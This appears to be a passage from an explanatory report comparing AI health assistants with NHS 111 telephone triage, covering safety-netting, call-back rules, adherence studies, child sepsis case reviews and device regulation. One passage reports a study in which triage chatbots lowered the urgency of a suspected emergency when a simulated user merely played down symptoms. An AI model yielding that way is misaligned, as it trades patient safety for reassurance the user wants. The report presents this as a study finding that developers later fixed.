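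A long list of warning signs may help a user who closes the app without answering any questions, since it could be the only useful thing they read. But the assistant can also protect that user by giving the two or three most dangerous signs before asking its questions. Once the user has answered, the assistant can drop most of the conditions about current symptoms and use the space for a plan.

### How tests score conditional advice

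Most tests of AI triage give no credit for safety-netting. Fraile Navarro and colleagues let six models answer in free text, but instructed the AI judges to score the main recommendation and ignore contingency advice. Yet 60% of the 720 free-text replies made more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 replies (71%) did so.

Some of those conditions were real safety-netting, such as "if the tightness returns within four hours, go now". Others were unfinished triage, such as advice to go to hospital if a blood sugar reading was high. The counts came from a keyword search, so they measure how often models wrote conditions, not whether the conditions were right.

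If scoring ignores the conditions, two replies that advise an asthma patient to be seen today would receive the same letter, even if only one said when to stop waiting and go to hospital. But giving full credit for any condition would be worse, because adding "seek help if it gets worse" would then excuse every missed emergency. It would be fairer to score the main recommendation first, and then whether the conditions would have caught this patient's deterioration in time.

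A few newer tests come closer to scoring the safety net itself. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates the safeguards in real ChatGPT conversations from four countries on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply that suggests caution without specifics gets a 4, and a 7 requires specific thresholds, several contingencies and a response to every identified risk. The scale rightly rewards detail, but the dizziness reply might also score well, because the description of a 7 doesn't require the advice to be short or easy to follow.

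*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) scores whether an assistant recommends home care before the patient has answered any question, with emergency warnings exempt. It also scores whether the conversation contains a summary that the patient could read out to a clinician. A father who rings 111 at 4 a.m. after two hours with a chatbot would benefit from such a summary.

A model has to recognise uncertainty before it can admit it. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 453 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In 180 of them, physicians had judged that the need for emergency care depended on missing facts. Five models put between 62% and 86% of these in the right category. This suggests that models can often recognise when advice should be conditional,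 but they only chose a category, so the result doesn't show what they would have told the patient.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. You et al. gave one of the models, Jev, 135 decisions from CARE-Bench, of which 37 called for more information. When Jev had to choose between four actions, it requested more information in only three of the 37. When asked separately whether it had enough information to recommend care, it answered no in 36 of them, but also in 54 of the 98 decisions where it did have enough.

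Safety-netting also has to work when the user wants reassurance. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of triage chatbots on simulated patients in several languages. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child. But when the user then played down the symptoms without giving new facts, the chatbots lowered the urgency and ended the conversation with no further action. A version for Kenya at first stuck to its assessment in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers revised it, versions built on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, a medical model, did so in all of them. The fault therefore seems fixable, at least for the kinds of minimising that developers have thought to test.

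None of these tests measures whether a person could use the advice. Researchers could test this by showing parents an assistant's reply or a transcript of a nurse's advice, waiting an hour or two, and then describing a change in the child. They would measure the share of parents who rang the right number soon enough. The assistant's advice would have one advantage because it is already in writing, whereas GPs gave written advice in only four of the 96 recorded calls.

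### Two versions for the feverish child

Suppose it is 2 a.m. and the father has answered the questions. His son wakes properly and recognises him, is breathing normally, has no rash or stiff neck, is taking sips of water, and had a wet nappy at bedtime. The advice is to stay at home and ring the surgery in the morning. If the boy had hardly passed urine since lunch, or his father couldn't wake him properly, he would need further assessment that night, and safety-netting would not justify waiting.

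A generic version might read:

> This sounds like a viral infection. Give him plenty of fluids, keep an eye on him, and seek medical help if he gets worse or you are worried.

A version for this child at this hour might read:

> He can stay at home for now, but a description can't show what is causing the fever, and he could get worse before morning. **Ring 999 at once** if he is hard to wake or won't stay awake, is struggling to breathe, has a fit, has a stiff neck, has blue, grey or blotchy skin or lips, or has a rash that doesn't fade when you press a glass against it. **Offer him small drinks, and set alarms for 4 a.m. and 6 a.m.** Each time, turn on the light, wake him, check that he knows you, breathes easily and takes a drink, and look at his skin all over. **Ring 111** if he refuses to drink, if his nappy is still dry at 6 a.m., or if he seems more ill or you feel more worried than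 you do now. Otherwise, ring your surgery when it opens at 8 a.m. Keep this message to read out if you ring. Before you go, which signs would make you ring 999?

The emergency signs follow the NHS's advice for parents of feverish children. NICE advises parents to check a feverish child during the night, and to seek help again if the child seems less well or the parents are more worried than before. The times are an example, and a nurse would adjust them to the child's condition.

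The generic version contains nothing false, but it leaves the father to decide what "worse" means, when to look and whom to ring, and its confident first sentence gives him a reason to go back to sleep. The longer version specifies all three while he is still awake enough to read them. It is also harder on him, because he has to get up twice and wake a sick child who may be sleeping peacefully. A nurse who had heard the boy chatting in the background might reasonably ask for one check instead of two.

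Both phone numbers are right only in England and a few other places, so an assistant has to give users elsewhere their local numbers. It also has to keep to the plan. If the father replies that the boy is probably just tired, the 4 a.m. check should stay, because he has reported nothing new.

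## What happens after the advice is given?

If a nurse decides that a feverish child should be seen before morning, her service can book the appointment or send an ambulance. An AI assistant usually leaves the parent to arrange care. This difference matters less if callers ignore telephone advice, as many appear to, or if they wait so long for a nurse that an instant reply would have helped them more.

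### What a telephone service can arrange

An NHS 111 call handler can send an ambulance, queue the patient for a call-back, or put the caller on hold and transfer the call directly to a clinician (a warm transfer). Under NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026), services count patients who need a clinician within 20 minutes separately from those who can wait longer.

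The service also booked 3.7 million appointments in the year to March 2026. NHS England counted 1.35 million at GP practices and hubs, 473,100 at urgent treatment centres and 279,600 timed slots at emergency departments, besides the million at out-of-hours treatment centres or in patients' homes. But the service told 7.5 million callers to contact primary care and 1.2 million to go to a major emergency department, so many of them had to arrange the next step themselves.

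NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement October 2023* (2023) mentions a count of NHS 111 online users who accepted a call-back, so the web version can also pass people to a nurse without their having to phone.

At Primary Care 24, an out-of-hours provider in Liverpool, staff check for earlier calls about the same patient during the current or previous out-of-hours period (*Repeat Out-of-Hours Calls About the Same Patient in a Short Time Period*, 2020). The 2007 Penny Campbell inquiry found failings in how out-of-hours services managed calls and recommended that repeat callers be offered a face-to-face assessment. A father who rang at 2 a.m., 4 a.m. and 6 a.m. would have a good case for being offered one, even if none of the calls sounded alarming by itself.

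### Waiting for a person

NHS 111 took an average of 54 seconds to answer calls in the year to March 2026. By June, the average had risen to 81 seconds and callers were abandoning 4.6% of calls, about 2,500 a day, according to NHS England. Its *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2026) shows almost the same figures for July. The standards are no more than 20 seconds to answer and no more than 3% of calls abandoned, according to a document on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site.

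The average wait excludes time spent in the recorded menus. It also excludes abandoned calls, so someone who gives up after ten minutes has no effect on the figure. Because it combines all hours of the day, it can't show how long a parent waits at 2 a.m.

Still, the service was much slower in 2022. That year, 18% of callers gave up, and the average wait reached 25 minutes in December, according to an analysis for the Liberal Democrats that the Jersey Evening Post reported. An assistant that replied in seconds would have had a far larger advantage that winter than it has now.

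Patients usually wait longer for a clinician. Staff at Primary Care 24 tell them to expect a call within 20 minutes, 60 minutes or six hours, depending on priority, and to ring 111 if they get worse in the meantime. Primary Care 24's *Comfort Calls* (2021) also provides for receptionists to ring less urgent patients who are still waiting.

The national target is for at least 90% of call-backs to come within the agreed time. NHS England requires services to report the average wait and the time within which 95% of patients get their call, but neither figure appears in its June summary. The wait is measured only until the clinician first tries to ring, so a nurse who reaches voicemail after 19 minutes has met a 20-minute limit, even if she doesn't speak to the patient for another hour.

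The draft *KMS 111 Clinical Tail Audit Procedure* (2024) from SECAmb, the ambulance service for south-east England, uses a stricter measure. Staff measure the time until a clinician reaches the patient, then score the risk and review the case for harm.

An AI assistant avoids these queues, but an instant answer leads to earlier treatment only if the user can act on it. If the assistant tells the father at 2 a.m. that his son needs a doctor within six hours, he may have to ring 111 to find one, and he then joins the same queue a few minutes later than if he had called first.

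### When nobody picks up

Providers' internal rules go further than the three attempts that the NHS promises patients. Urgent Care 24's *Failure to Contact Patients* (2018), from the organisation now called Primary Care 24, sets these limits:

| Priority | First attempt within | Further attempts within |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Urgent | 15–20 minutes | 20 minutes |
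| Less urgent | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Least urgent ("green") | 6 hours | 2 hours |

After a failed attempt to reach the patient by phone, the shift manager looks for another number in the patient databases and can check the original number with NHS 111. Staff may not simply cancel the call. After the third failed attempt, the clinician must immediately assess the risk from the information available and either stand the case down or send someone to the patient's home.

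The rules have weak points. If the two-hour limit applies to each further attempt, a "green" patient could be out of contact for ten hours before anyone decides on a visit. The provider may also make fewer attempts when it is very busy, which is when patients are most likely to have already waited a long time.

Wilson (2023), in *Patients who Cannot be Contacted by Telephone*, describes what Badger, an out-of-hours provider in the West Midlands, does when a patient doesn't answer. An automated system rings three times, then closes the case on its own records and texts the patient to contact NHS 111. A call handler then rings by hand, and if that fails, staff check the number against the recording of the original 111 call. A patient may therefore get a text about a closed case while staff are still trying to reach them.

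If clinicians can't get through either, they ask a supervisor to find out whether the patient has turned up with the ambulance service or at a local emergency department. If that fails, they consider a home visit, an ambulance or the police. Only a clinician may close the case, after considering how serious the problem could be, whether the patient is alone or vulnerable, and whether any carer is reliable.

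Suppose the father has fallen asleep with his phone on silent and doesn't answer. The clinician knows that the boy has an adult with him and was drinking and breathing normally at 2 a.m., so might reasonably close the case and ask the GP to follow up. If a woman who lives alone and had reported chest pain didn't answer, that could justify sending an ambulance.

### Do callers follow the advice?

*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017 to visits to major emergency departments in the next 48 hours. The table shows how many people went to one of these departments after each kind of advice. Caller numbers marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

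| Disposition | Callers | Went to an emergency department | Share of those visitors admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 417,537 | 69.7% | 50.9% |
| Go to an emergency department | 241,174 | 68.6% | 15.8% |
| Primary or community care | about 2.2 million | 8.5% | – |
| Self-care | about 560,000 | 18.2% | – |
| Primary care and self-care combined | 2,767,106 | 10.5% | 36.7% |

The study's best-known figure is 10.5%, which its abstract rounds to 11%. Sexton and colleagues cite it as the share of self-care patients who went to an emergency department, but it also covers the much larger group whom NHS 111 had sent to primary care. The figure for self-care alone is 18.2%. Even that isn't a reliable measure of how many callers ignored advice, because Lewis and colleagues counted callers who hung up before getting any recommendation as self-care. Some of them may have hung up because they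 had decided to go to hospital.

Half of those in the self-care group who attended had arrived within about an hour of the call, nearly as fast as the people NHS 111 had told to go. Patients who waited at home until they got worse would probably have arrived later, so many of these callers seem to have rejected the advice at once or never received any.

Of the emergency department visitors whom NHS 111 had directed to primary care or self-care, 88% were classed as "urgent", meaning that they received tests, treatment or a referral that required a major emergency department. They did not necessarily need help within minutes, and the telephone advice was not necessarily wrong. Someone told to see a GP within two hours may have done so and been sent on to hospital, and someone told to go to hospital if the pain got worse may have followed that advice. The records don't include GP visits or conditional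 advice, so Lewis and colleagues could not distinguish these patients from those who ignored the advice.

NHS 111 did distinguish sicker callers from healthier ones. Among all callers, hospitals admitted 3.8% of those directed to primary care or self-care and about 26% of those given the two most urgent dispositions. Among emergency department visitors, the admission rates were almost identical, at 37% for those directed to less urgent care and 38% for those sent an ambulance or directed to an emergency department. The rates were similar because the first group included only people who felt ill enough to override or go beyond the advice.

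Paramedics treat some people at home and take others straight to a ward, so having no recorded emergency department visit doesn't always mean that the patient refused to go. But nearly a third of the callers told to make their own way to an emergency department did not reach one covered by the study. Some may have gone to a minor injuries unit, which the study didn't count, and some probably felt better or thought the advice excessive.

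Callers given a shorter time limit for primary care were also more likely to go to an emergency department. When NHS 111 advised primary care within one hour, 15% went, compared with 3.4% when the limit was 24 hours. The one-hour group was presumably sicker, but Lewis and colleagues suggest that there may also have been too few appointments at short notice.

London callers seemed even less likely to follow advice. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022) found in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* that the next recorded contact matched the advice in 49% of 759,138 cases. The share was 81% when the advice was self-care, 67% for an ambulance, 43% for an emergency department and 35% for primary care.

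The figure for compliance with advice to seek primary care is probably much too low. The linked records included out-of-hours GPs but apparently not ordinary surgeries, so a patient who saw her own doctor the next morning would count as having ignored the advice. This may also explain why callers seemed more compliant out of hours (52%) than during the day (42%). When the advice was self-care, a parent who rang back because the child was worse counted as non-compliant, even though good safety-netting includes telling parents to do this.

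Adherence was somewhat higher in earlier studies. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis with a combined figure of 62%. They also quote results for Australian callers aged 45 and over, the group that Tran, Gibson and colleagues studied in *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* (2017). Among these callers, adherence was 69% for advice to go to an emergency department immediately, 65% for advice to see a doctor and 78% for self-care advice. The closest figure for children comes from north-west London, where 64% of those NHS 111 directed to an emergency department arrived within ten hours.

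People were more likely to follow advice that matched what they expected to hear. This is worrying because triage is most useful to callers who have misjudged their own condition.

### What an AI assistant can arrange

In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a dedicated space where people could connect health data and apps. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature's release to adults across the United States, who can link medical records and Apple Health so that the assistant can explain their information and track changes. Access to this information could improve the advice, because the assistant might know that a child's father has asthma or that a user takes blood thinners, but it doesn't by itself get anyone seen by a doctor.

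OpenAI also sells a separate product to healthcare organisations. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, introduces agents that operate healthcare software. A clinic could in principle use such an agent to book appointments, but would still have to offer the slots.

Symptom software is most closely linked to care when a health service runs or has adopted it, as with NHS 111 online and Healthdirect Australia's planned assistant. In Portugal, the private hospital network CUF has added Ada Health's symptom assessment to its patient app, where people can also book care.

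Calling an ambulance automatically would be a much bigger step. Suppose an assistant handled 100,000 conversations about symptoms, 1% of them emergencies, and rang 999 whenever it judged that the user needed hospital immediately. Even if it caught every emergency, a false alarm rate of 10%, about the same as ChatGPT Health's on written cases, would produce 9,900 unnecessary calls and 1,000 necessary ones. A button that lets the user ring 999 would avoid most of these unnecessary calls, but it depends on a frightened person deciding to press it.

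Software can send a check-in message at 4 a.m. at almost no cost, but handling a missed reply is harder. The assistant could try again every 20 minutes, as a nurse would, but it may not know the family's address and has no arrangement with anyone who could visit. It also can't tell whether the father is asleep because the child has settled or has already left for the hospital. Checking in with no plan for a missed reply might be harmful if the father thinks it means someone is watching over his son.

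### Do people act on advice from software?

Advice protects a patient only if it is right and the patient follows it, although some people will seek care despite wrong reassurance. If *s* is the share of emergencies that triage identifies, *a* the share of those patients who go to hospital when told to, and *b* the share of missed patients who go anyway, then

Share of emergencies that reach hospital = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

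Suppose, using invented figures, that a nurse identifies 85% of emergencies and 70% of those patients go to hospital, while an AI assistant identifies 95% but only 60% go. If one in ten of the patients each adviser misses goes anyway, 61% of the nurse's emergencies reach hospital and 57.5% of the assistant's, so the nurse does slightly better despite being less accurate. Nobody appears to have measured how often people follow a general AI assistant's advice to go to hospital. The large Copilot study recorded no outcomes, and in the trial by Bean and colleagues, participants who overlooked a chatbot's correct suggestions were only acting as patients.

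For older software, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review, found only two studies that reported whether users followed the advice. In one, an evaluation of NHS pilots, users told to ring 999 or go to an emergency department tended to say they would see a GP or manage by themselves instead. The other followed up users of a Dutch triage website, but only 35 people replied, of whom 20 (57%) said they had followed its advice. With so few replies, the true figure could easily be from about 40% to 70%, and people who reply may be more likely to have followed the advice than those who don't.

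Ada's tool has since had larger tests. It is older than today's chatbots and works differently. According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, it asks a series of questions, then uses a Bayesian network, which estimates how probable each condition is given the answers, to suggest conditions and an urgency level.

*Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* reports that 86% of 494 patients in a British GP's waiting room said an AI symptom assessment would not have changed their decision about what to do next. Of the 69 who would have changed it, 63 would have chosen less urgent care and six an emergency department. The patients had already booked and travelled to an appointment, so they had less reason to change their plans than someone at home.

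The strongest evidence that software can affect what patients do is Cotte and colleagues' study in CUF's app, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2026. It enrolled 1,470 adults, who said what they planned to do before and after using the Ada symptom checker. The researchers then used health records to track what the patients did, and a blinded panel of physicians judged whether those actions were appropriate. Ada Health was closely involved in the study. Its announcement names the first author, Fabienne Cotte, as the company's clinical studies adviser.

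Ada Health's *Care utilization*, a marketing page, reports that 33% of patients revised their plans immediately after the assessment. Of those who had planned to visit an emergency department, 38.5% chose less urgent care. The percentage alone doesn't show how many of them needed emergency care, so it can't establish whether the change was beneficial or dangerous.

The page also advertises a 216% increase in patients making clinically appropriate decisions. This means the number slightly more than tripled. If both counts cover the same patients, fewer than a third can have been making appropriate decisions beforehand, which left a lot of room for improvement.

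The study's registration on Veeva's trials website describes it as a quality improvement project. It compared people's plans before and after an assessment, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds without one. The participants were adults using a private network's app, so the results may not hold for a parent with a sick child and no such app. Patients could also book care in the same place, so the study can't separate the effect of Ada's advice from the effect of easy booking.

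## Who finds and corrects mistakes?

Suppose the father follows telephone advice to wait until morning, and by then his son is in intensive care. NHS 111 can play back the call, check each answer against the protocol and see who made the decision. If the advice came from an AI assistant, the company that runs it probably still has the conversation, but doesn't know that the boy went to hospital.

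### How NHS 111 learns of its errors

Providers must audit recorded calls every month, as NHS England (2026) explained in a letter to a coroner. Auditors check skills such as probing when a caller's answer is unclear. Staff who do badly get feedback, coaching or retraining.

Audits are better at finding common faults than rare, dangerous ones. Suppose an auditor listens to five random calls per worker each month, and 1.7% of calls are under-triaged, the rate Sexton and colleagues found for clinicians. The chance that one worker's monthly sample includes an under-triaged call is about 8%. The auditor can hear that a worker skipped a question but may never learn what happened to the patient.

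Complaints and incident reports identify mistakes after someone has been harmed. They miss cases where the family never realises that the advice was wrong, and hospital staff treating a very ill child may not know what a call handler said six hours earlier. Researchers can find these cases by linking calls to hospital records, but they have done this for only a few services.

When a patient dies, a coroner may investigate. If the coroner thinks that others could die in the same way, the coroner must by law report this to an organisation with the power to act. The organisation has 56 days to say what it will do and when, or explain why it will do nothing. Regional medical directors and other staff at NHS England discuss every report that NHS England receives.

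A review can also conclude that the protocol worked as designed. After the death of a baby, Oscar, NHS England (2025) audited the 111 call. His symptoms had not met the criteria for an immediate ambulance, but his father's answer that he wasn't behaving normally led to a GP assessment within an hour. Such an audit can establish that staff followed the rules, but someone still has to judge whether an hour was soon enough.

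Some reviews fail for mundane reasons. Sam Morrish, a three-year-old from Devon, died of sepsis in 2010 after contacts that included NHS Direct. In March 2011 a patient safety manager emailed NHS Direct's regional governance lead three times to ask for a timeline and a report. According to the health service ombudsman, PHSO, the lead was on leave and did not see the emails until 30 March, five days before the meeting to investigate the death. HSJ's *Second investigation report into death of Sam Morrish* reports that the ombudsman later judged NHS Direct's review flawed and found that the organisations involved had not investigated independently or cooperated properly.

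### The death of William Mead

William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis on 14 December 2014. GPs had seen him six times in the preceding months. The day before he died, his mother rang NHS 111 and was told that his condition was not urgent and that someone would ring back within six hours. An out-of-hours doctor rang after three hours. William was sleeping peacefully, and the doctor thought the boy could wait until morning. His mother found him dead just after eight the next morning, according to The Independent's *Baby William's fate was sealed*.

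NHS England published its investigation in January 2016. Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, told the House of Commons that William would probably have survived if local services had acted differently at the points where they missed opportunities. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th January 2016* (2016) reproduces the debate. The mistakes involved three services and the software:

- GPs did not properly recognise or treat his chest infection and pneumonia during his last six to eight weeks. The investigators cited poor understanding of sepsis in children and pressure to prescribe fewer antibiotics and refer fewer patients to hospital.
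- The 111 call handler should have probed more and immediately passed the call to a nurse or doctor, according to BBC News' *The wider lessons of William's death*. Handlers' training had taught them not to depart from the script.
- NHS Pathways did not pick up some signs of sepsis, including a fall in temperature from very high to low.
- The out-of-hours doctor did not recognise the illness and could not see the details of William's GP visits since October, as Healthcare Leader reported.

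RCNi's *Mother of baby who died of sepsis* reports that William's mother called for clinicians to staff the 111 line. Heidi Alexander, then shadow health secretary, said the investigators had concluded that a doctor or nurse taking her call would probably have seen the need for urgent action. But a doctor did speak to the family that night and took the boy's sleep as reassuring. A clinician is more likely to recognise danger, but this doctor did not have the history of repeated GP visits, which might have changed the decision.

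NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) lists who is responsible for each action. The table matches the main findings to the changes.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Protocol missed signs of sepsis | New question for under-fives about being severely ill with cold hands or feet; a higher minimum urgency for some answers |
| Handler did not probe or refer | Training in probing and in recognising complex calls; more calls passed to clinicians |
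| Doctor could not see earlier GP visits | Wider sharing of records; a possible new opening question about recent NHS contact |
| GPs did not recognise the illness | Template for assessing feverish children at the family's practice; sepsis training |

NHS England delayed a software release to include the new rules, and services began using it on 9 May 2016, almost 17 months after William died. If a baby under one was cool, cold or clammy, even with no other symptoms, the least urgent advice a handler could now give was to go to an emergency department within an hour. That rule would not have covered William, who had already turned one. For children his age, the equivalent change was that confusion now led to urgent primary care within two hours at the latest.

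NHS England also told services to make sure callers accepted the advice as reasonable and felt understood. Checking this gives a worried mother a chance to object before the call ends. NHS England's response lists actions and deadlines but includes no measure of whether handlers missed sepsis in fewer children afterwards.

### Two later deaths

Some of the same problems recurred in the case of Oliver Shelley, who died in July 2024 after his parents told call staff they feared meningitis. The handler looked for a meningitis pathway, but NHS Pathways is organised by symptom and has none. The handler asked a senior colleague, who was not a clinician either, then put the case in the queue for a clinician because no single symptom stood out.

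NHS England's review found that the protocol could have identified the emergency, but the handler never reached the relevant questions. If the handler had chosen behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache, the software would have displayed questions about whether Oliver could carry out normal activities and then whether he had a rash that didn't fade under pressure. The answers would have led to an ambulance being sent.

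The coroner had asked for a dedicated sepsis algorithm. NHS England replied that it builds sepsis questions into more than 100 pathways, so that the software can catch sepsis even when the caller doesn't suspect it. That is a good reason to organise questions by symptom, but it doesn't help a handler who can't choose a symptom. Handlers should get a clinician's help immediately in that case, and also after three "not sure" answers. NHS England had promised to widen referrals of complex calls after William's death, eight years earlier. The local ambulance service has since told staff to involve a clinician earlier and introduced software that moves higher-risk patients up the queue.

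The second case exposed a difference between protocols. Theo Tuikubulau, aged three, died of sepsis in Devon in July 2022. His mother had told call staff that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. MPDS, the protocol used by Devon's 999 service, put him in category 1, the most urgent ambulance category. NHS Pathways, the protocol used by 111, put him in category 2. The coroner, Louise Wiltshire, reported in *Theo Tuikubulau* (2026) that NHS England had acknowledged the difference. NHS Pathways did not ask about blue lips or skin, so a parent's mention of them could not itself trigger category 1.

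Wiltshire then asked how both systems could have triaged Theo correctly, as the inquest had heard, yet reached different answers. NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) focuses mainly on the child's level of consciousness. It advises staff to treat a child under five who drifts in and out of consciousness as unconscious. Test calls handled this way produced category 1 on both systems. NHS England promised to send this advice to all 111 and 999 services by the end of June 2026, nearly four years after Theo died.

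The letter leaves part of the problem unresolved. For a child who is fully conscious but struggling to breathe, MPDS still gives category 1, while NHS Pathways has more questions and may give category 2. The letter does not describe any new question about blue lips.

### Who is responsible, and who can change the protocol?

A nurse is personally accountable for her advice. She must be registered with the Nursing and Midwifery Council to practise in the UK, and the council can restrict her practice or remove her from the register. NHS Digital tells clinicians to apply their own knowledge and not to rely solely on the software, so a nurse can't defend a dangerous decision just by saying she followed it. Call handlers have no equivalent register. In Oliver's case, the coroner worried that the title "Emergency Medical Advisor", which some ambulance services give call handlers, could mislead the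 public, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Oliver Shelley*.

The provider employs the staff and needs a licence to use NHS Pathways. Under the licence, it must have trained clinicians available at all times to advise handlers and take over calls. The provider is also responsible for delays. NHS England designs the protocol on the assumption that help arrives on time, so a sound rule can fail if callers wait too long for a clinician.

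NHS England is the software's manufacturer. Registered doctors, nurses and paramedics write it, and an independent group hosted by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges oversees the safety of its dispositions. New versions usually appear every 12 weeks, and staff must complete training on each one. Changes can come from new evidence, requests or feedback from providers, according to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 50.2.0* (2025). That release, for example, changed the triage of people who have been strangled.

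Central control also lets the protocol's writers refuse a change. In July 2026, they considered a proposal from the London Ambulance Service to add previous neurosurgery to the guidance that helps handlers choose a pathway. They reviewed the case a day after receiving it and declined. NHS England (2026) told the coroner that this was because the system works from symptoms rather than from every possible operation or illness. A protocol that added a rule after every death would become harder to use, and handlers already struggle to choose between pathways. But the refusal and its reason are on record with a date, and an organisation has to defend the decision.

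### What does Class 1 status require?

NHS 111 states on its website that the online service is a Class 1 medical device, the lowest risk class. NHS Pathways is also a Class 1 device. The manufacturer must define the product's intended use, assess its risks, keep technical records, register the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and report serious incidents to it. NHS England also designs NHS Pathways to international standards for quality management, risk management and software development, and to an NHS standard for clinical risk.

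The manufacturer of an ordinary Class 1 product can declare that it meets the rules without approval from an outside body. HealthHero's *SA Instructions For Use V4*, the manual for a commercial symptom checker, describes this kind of self-declaration. Class 1 status does not oblige a manufacturer to publish an under-triage rate.

A guide for developers from the NHS Innovation Service puts software in Class III, the highest class, if it informs clinical decisions that could lead to death. The software that decides who gets an ambulance is in a low class, probably because the older European rules, on which Britain based its own, were more lenient towards software. HealthHero's product is Class I under the old rules and a "legacy device" under the EU's newer ones. Legacy status lets such products stay on sale for a time, although the new rules would require an outside body to assess them.

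### How regulators treat AI assistants

In the UK, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its developer says it is for. A general-purpose language model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims, according to MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). A model developed, adapted or promoted for medical purposes probably is one. A father could therefore get the same answer about his son from two products built on the same model, even though a regulator oversees only one of them.

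ChatGPT Health shows the effect of this distinction. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in January 2026 that this version of ChatGPT, designed for health questions, would not be available in the UK or the EU until the company had dealt with additional compliance requirements. People in both places could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms.

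In the United States, OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as neither a diagnostic nor a symptom-screening tool. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has left health chatbots unregulated, according to *AI in Medicine*, an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. The article argues that a company cannot escape regulation merely by disclaiming a medical purpose when it knows that users ask medical questions. The argument is strong for symptom advice, because a disclaimer doesn't change what a frightened user types. But if regulators treated every general chatbot as a medical device, companies might make their assistants refuse health questions, which would leave some people with no advice.

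The UK has begun to reconsider its rules on healthcare AI. MHRA (2025) asked for evidence on how to regulate it, citing a survey in which just under one person in ten said a chatbot was their most frequent source of health information. The call for evidence received 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so the percentage doesn't measure public opinion.

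The independent commission that considered this evidence published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It called for new AI tools to reach patients in stages, for continuous monitoring and for stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026), but this doesn't by itself change the status of any chatbot.

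### What can an AI company learn from its logs?

An AI company can log every conversation, rather than reviewing a monthly sample, and use software to search them all for a known fault, such as advising people with a sudden severe headache to lie down. Once it has a correction, it can give it to every user within hours. NHS England has to issue a release and wait for thousands of staff to learn it, and some will still forget the new rule on night shifts.

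A fault spreads just as quickly. Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations about symptoms a day, and one in 100 concerns an emergency. If an update raised its miss rate by one percentage point, 100 more people a day would get advice that was not urgent enough. A careless nurse endangers only her own callers, whereas a gap in NHS Pathways can affect callers throughout England. But a Pathways call handler who feels uneasy can still fetch a clinician.

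New faults can also appear without anyone meaning to change the advice. The MHRA has been testing AI devices with their developers in its AI Airlock programme. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that products based on language models can change their behaviour significantly and move outside their intended purpose. It also warns that people who supervise a usually accurate system tend to check it less carefully over time. A clinician who reviews AI advice may therefore catch fewer mistakes in the second year than in the first month.

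To investigate a death, a company would need the exact model and instructions that produced the advice. NHS Pathways has numbered releases, so investigators can establish which questions a call handler saw. Researchers who tried to explain ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies found that outsiders cannot establish which model and instructions it used.

The larger gap is that the logs don't include outcomes. A log records that the assistant told a father to wait, but not whether his son recovered. Software that reviews the logs can only compare the advice with another judgement of the same words. Like an expert panel listening to a call, it can't check the advice against what happened to the patient.

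OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have released research on health conversations, but none appears to publish an under-triage rate from ordinary use, a regular count of health incidents, or the changes it made after each incident.

No independent body appears able to link consumers' conversations with AI assistants to their hospital records. This is becoming technically easier, since Americans can now connect their medical records to ChatGPT. With users' consent, a university or regulator could count how many people were in hospital the day after the assistant told them to stay at home. The company would have to share the conversations, and patients would have to trust the researchers with both sets of data.

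Members of the public can report some problems. During the pandemic, MHRA's *Advice for members of the public and professional users* asked people to report health apps whose information seemed unsafe. Such reports depend on the user realising that the advice was bad. A coroner could send a report to an AI company, but would first have to know that the person who died, or a relative, had consulted a chatbot, whereas NHS 111 has a record of the call.

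### AI triage in the NHS App

England's health service will soon test whether its own AI tool can do better. In July 2026, NHS England announced in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* that AI triage in the NHS App would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then either directs the patient to a service, such as a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians, who decide how urgent the case is. Patients can still contact their practice in other ways.

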